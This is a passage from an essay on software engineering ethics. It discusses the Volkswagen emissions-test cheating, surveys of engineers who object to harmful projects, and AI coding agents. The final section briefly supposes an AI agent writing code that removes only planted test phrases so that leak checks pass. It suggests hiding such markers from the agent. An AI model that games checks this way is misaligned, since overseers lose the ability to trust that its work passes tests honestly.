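### The Volkswagen software

One of the 11 cases resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to detect regulators' tests and keep pollution within the legal limits during them, but the cars exceeded those limits on the road. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company about $30 billion, and by one estimate the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

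This case is easy to judge under either analysis. The extra pollution killed people, and most of the benefit went to Volkswagen. The maxim "when regulators test our product, we will make it behave differently so that it passes" is also self-defeating, because if every manufacturer acted on it, nobody would rely on the tests and passing one would be worthless.

Many of the participants said they would write the software anyway:

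| Group | Would write it | Unsure | Would not | Share who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 | 1 | 23 | 17% |
| Other students | 7 | 3 | 24 | 21% |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 | 1 | 27 | 43% |
| Other professionals | 21 | 3 | 32 | 38% |

At the end of the study, participants could mention news stories that the cases had reminded them of, and 19 students named the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better when they can see how their own work resembles a notorious case.

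That is plausible, and it supports teaching through cases, but the study did not randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen. Those who did may have followed the news more closely or already cared more about ethics. A student who recognises the case also knows which answer cost a company $30 billion, and might not notice the same kind of deception in software for testing medical devices. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, so the comparison couldn't be repeated with them. The other 104 may not have known about it, or may have known but not mentioned it.

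The real case also involved engineers who recognized a moral problem. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but didn't take them to the authorities, and the cars went on sale. Better training in Kant or Bentham would probably have given those engineers a clearer objection, but their managers could have ignored it just as easily.

### When the engineer can't decide

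Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had an ethical concern about a system they worked on, and what happened next. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

One interviewee had to write a feature that rounded down the map coordinates of properties before checking whether they qualified for insurance. Dropping everything after the second decimal place, for example, can shift a house's recorded location by about a kilometre, so some owners would have wrongly lost access to certain kinds of cover. He suggested that the software answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

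He had done roughly what a good analysis requires, working out who would be harmed and finding a cheap design that avoided most of the harm. The same thing happened to an engineer whose boss wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had the app on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever a phone left the work site. The boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings but rejected the idea because it was too much work.

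Objecting is also harder for some people than others. Engineers with savings or no dependents found it easier. Those in the United States on a work visa might have to leave the country if they lost their job and couldn't quickly find another. Hostile managers made objecting harder for several respondents, but a few struggled to object because their boss was friendly and they didn't want to spoil the relationship.

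Widder and colleagues conclude that checklists, principles and ethics courses mostly help engineers spot problems, but that the engineers they heard from had already spotted theirs and lacked the power to get them fixed. This is a serious challenge to any use a team makes of moral theory, because a better analysis changes nothing if the decision belongs to a client who doesn't care.

The respondents chose to answer a survey about ethical concerns, though, so the study can't show how often engineers lose these arguments. Engineers who raised a problem and saw it fixed quickly may not remember it as an ethical concern. The survey also leaves out engineers who never notice a problem, and an analysis would help them most.

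### Objections that worked

Some of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed changed or stopped a product. An engineer who worked on simulations of construction cranes reported a possible safety fault. Crane accidents had recently been in the news, and the company investigated at once and traced the fault to a data-entry error. Another engineer believed that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He told his manager, "I'm not doing it", and said the manager would have to write him up or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether the hospital needed the update.

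A researcher on a face-recognition project worried about surveillance. He persuaded his managers to change the project's goal from identifying who is in a picture to verifying whether two pictures show the same person. He raised the ethical problem, but he also argued that the team had too few staff for identification, and he thought verification was easier to achieve.

Resigning occasionally works too. The engineer who had wanted to limit the location tracking left, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. More often the company hires a replacement. One person turned down a contract on ethical grounds, saw someone else take it, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept it and do the work badly.

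Similarly, another respondent who was asked to build a system for getting past spam filters deliberately wrote a poor one. This might be justified on utilitarian grounds, since fewer people would get spam, but not on duty-based grounds, because the engineer took the employer's money while pretending to do the job. The plan also works only until somebody tests the system properly. Openly refusing the work avoids both problems, but the engineer could be fired for it.

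The size of the request mattered in both the successes and the failures. Widder and colleagues sort concerns by whether they involve a bug, a feature, a whole product or the company's reason for existing, and find that concerns about the company's established goals were harder to resolve. The crane engineer asked for a correction that the company wanted anyway. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting, because the only possible request was that the founders close the business.

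An analysis therefore has the best chance of changing a product when it ends in a change that someone can approve and that the manager considers small. In the diary example, the text-stripping option takes 30,000 hours to build, or about 17 years of one person's work, which is too much for developers to fit around their other tasks. They could, however, shorten how long the server keeps each report, and their managers probably wouldn't object.

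The figures from a consequence analysis may help more here than a statement of duty, because a manager can compare them with the cost of the work. The face-recognition researcher got his way with an argument about staffing. Such arguments are useful, but an engineer who always defends a duty on financial grounds will have no argument when breaching it is profitable.

### How many would speak up

Larger surveys give a more hopeful picture of engineers' influence. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries, and 123 of them reported at least some ethical issues in their employer's software. Of those who reported issues, only about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene (30 of 121 who answered), and a similar share said that sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the final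 product (31 of 116).

These figures are people's opinions of their own influence, which are probably generous, and the participants were paid members of an online survey panel. About a third lived in Africa. People from richer countries and White respondents reported less influence, which may reflect different workplaces or different ways of answering. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that engineers are usually powerless. A company's priorities also seem to matter. Of the 22 people whose companies put release deadlines first when planning features, 14 found that this interfered with considering ethical issues.

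Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. About 74% would still build it, and 26% would refuse or take the matter to someone senior. Yet 78% agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine things like civil liberties and fair elections. Most (81%) also thought the personal beliefs of the chief executive or founder influenced their company's products a fair amount or a great deal.

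If each member of a team of eight had a 26% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would object is 91%. But team members' decisions aren't independent. If programmers go by what they think their colleagues find acceptable, as Sojer and colleagues found, each may stay quiet because the others do.

Engineers may also misjudge how much their colleagues care about ethical problems. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. About 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but they believed that only about 1% of people in their field felt that strongly. For harm to mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. A team leader could easily check for such misjudgments by collecting written answers like those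 in the Google workshops.

The same survey had discouraging results on whether people act on their concerns. Nearly all the respondents had studied some computing ethics, but when they ranked six aspects of a job by importance, pay came first (average rank 2.31) and ethical concerns came last (5.01). Abdalla and colleagues also told respondents when a company they had applied to was linked to a practice that worried them, and only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply there. Some thought that every large company did such things, and others thought that somebody else would take the job.

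People who rank ethics sixth may still consider it, because a ranking shows only the order. Someone who needs to pay the rent will put salary first whatever they think about privacy. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. Abdalla and colleagues argue that courses should prepare students to choose an employer, which is reasonable because an engineer has far more say over which company to join than over what that company sells.

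### When AI agents write the code

AI systems now write much of the code in many companies, which makes it less clear who makes design decisions. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to add crash reporting to an app without specifying a default setting. The agent has to pick one, and it may choose whatever is most common in other people's code. The engineer approves several thousand lines that afternoon without noticing the choice, so no one does a moral analysis of it.

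Using several agents wouldn't necessarily help. If one plans the feature, another writes it and a third reviews it, each may treat the default as settled, as a project team and its developers can.

One remedy would be to make a single named person responsible for every default in a product, no matter who or what wrote the code. That person would have a lot of influence, but having nobody responsible for these decisions would probably be worse.

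The team can also write the results of a duty analysis into the agent's instructions as testable requirements, as it would for a programmer. If the team checks for leaks by planting marker phrases in invented diaries, code that removes only those phrases would pass. So the team should change the phrases regularly and hide them from the agent that writes the code.

Some of the pressures that keep engineers quiet don't apply to an AI agent, which doesn't need a salary or a visa. But whether it questions a doubtful instruction depends on how its maker trained it and what instructions the company gives it. Volkswagen's managers had to overrule engineers who objected. If a company's agents simply carried out instructions, its managers wouldn't have to overrule anybody, and fewer people could later tell a regulator what happened.

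Language models might also do the analysis, by reading a specification and listing who could be harmed or which promises the design would break. There is little published evidence on how well they do this. The prototype by Zimmermann and colleagues that searches code and documents for threats to values was a test of feasibility, and the models in Seo and colleagues' training study agreed with students too readily to be much use as critics. A proper test would give models and human reviewers the specifications of products that later harmed people, mixed with those of harmless products, and count the problems they found and the false alarms. The products would have to be obscure, because a model trained on accounts of the Volkswagen scandal would have the same advantage as the 19 students.
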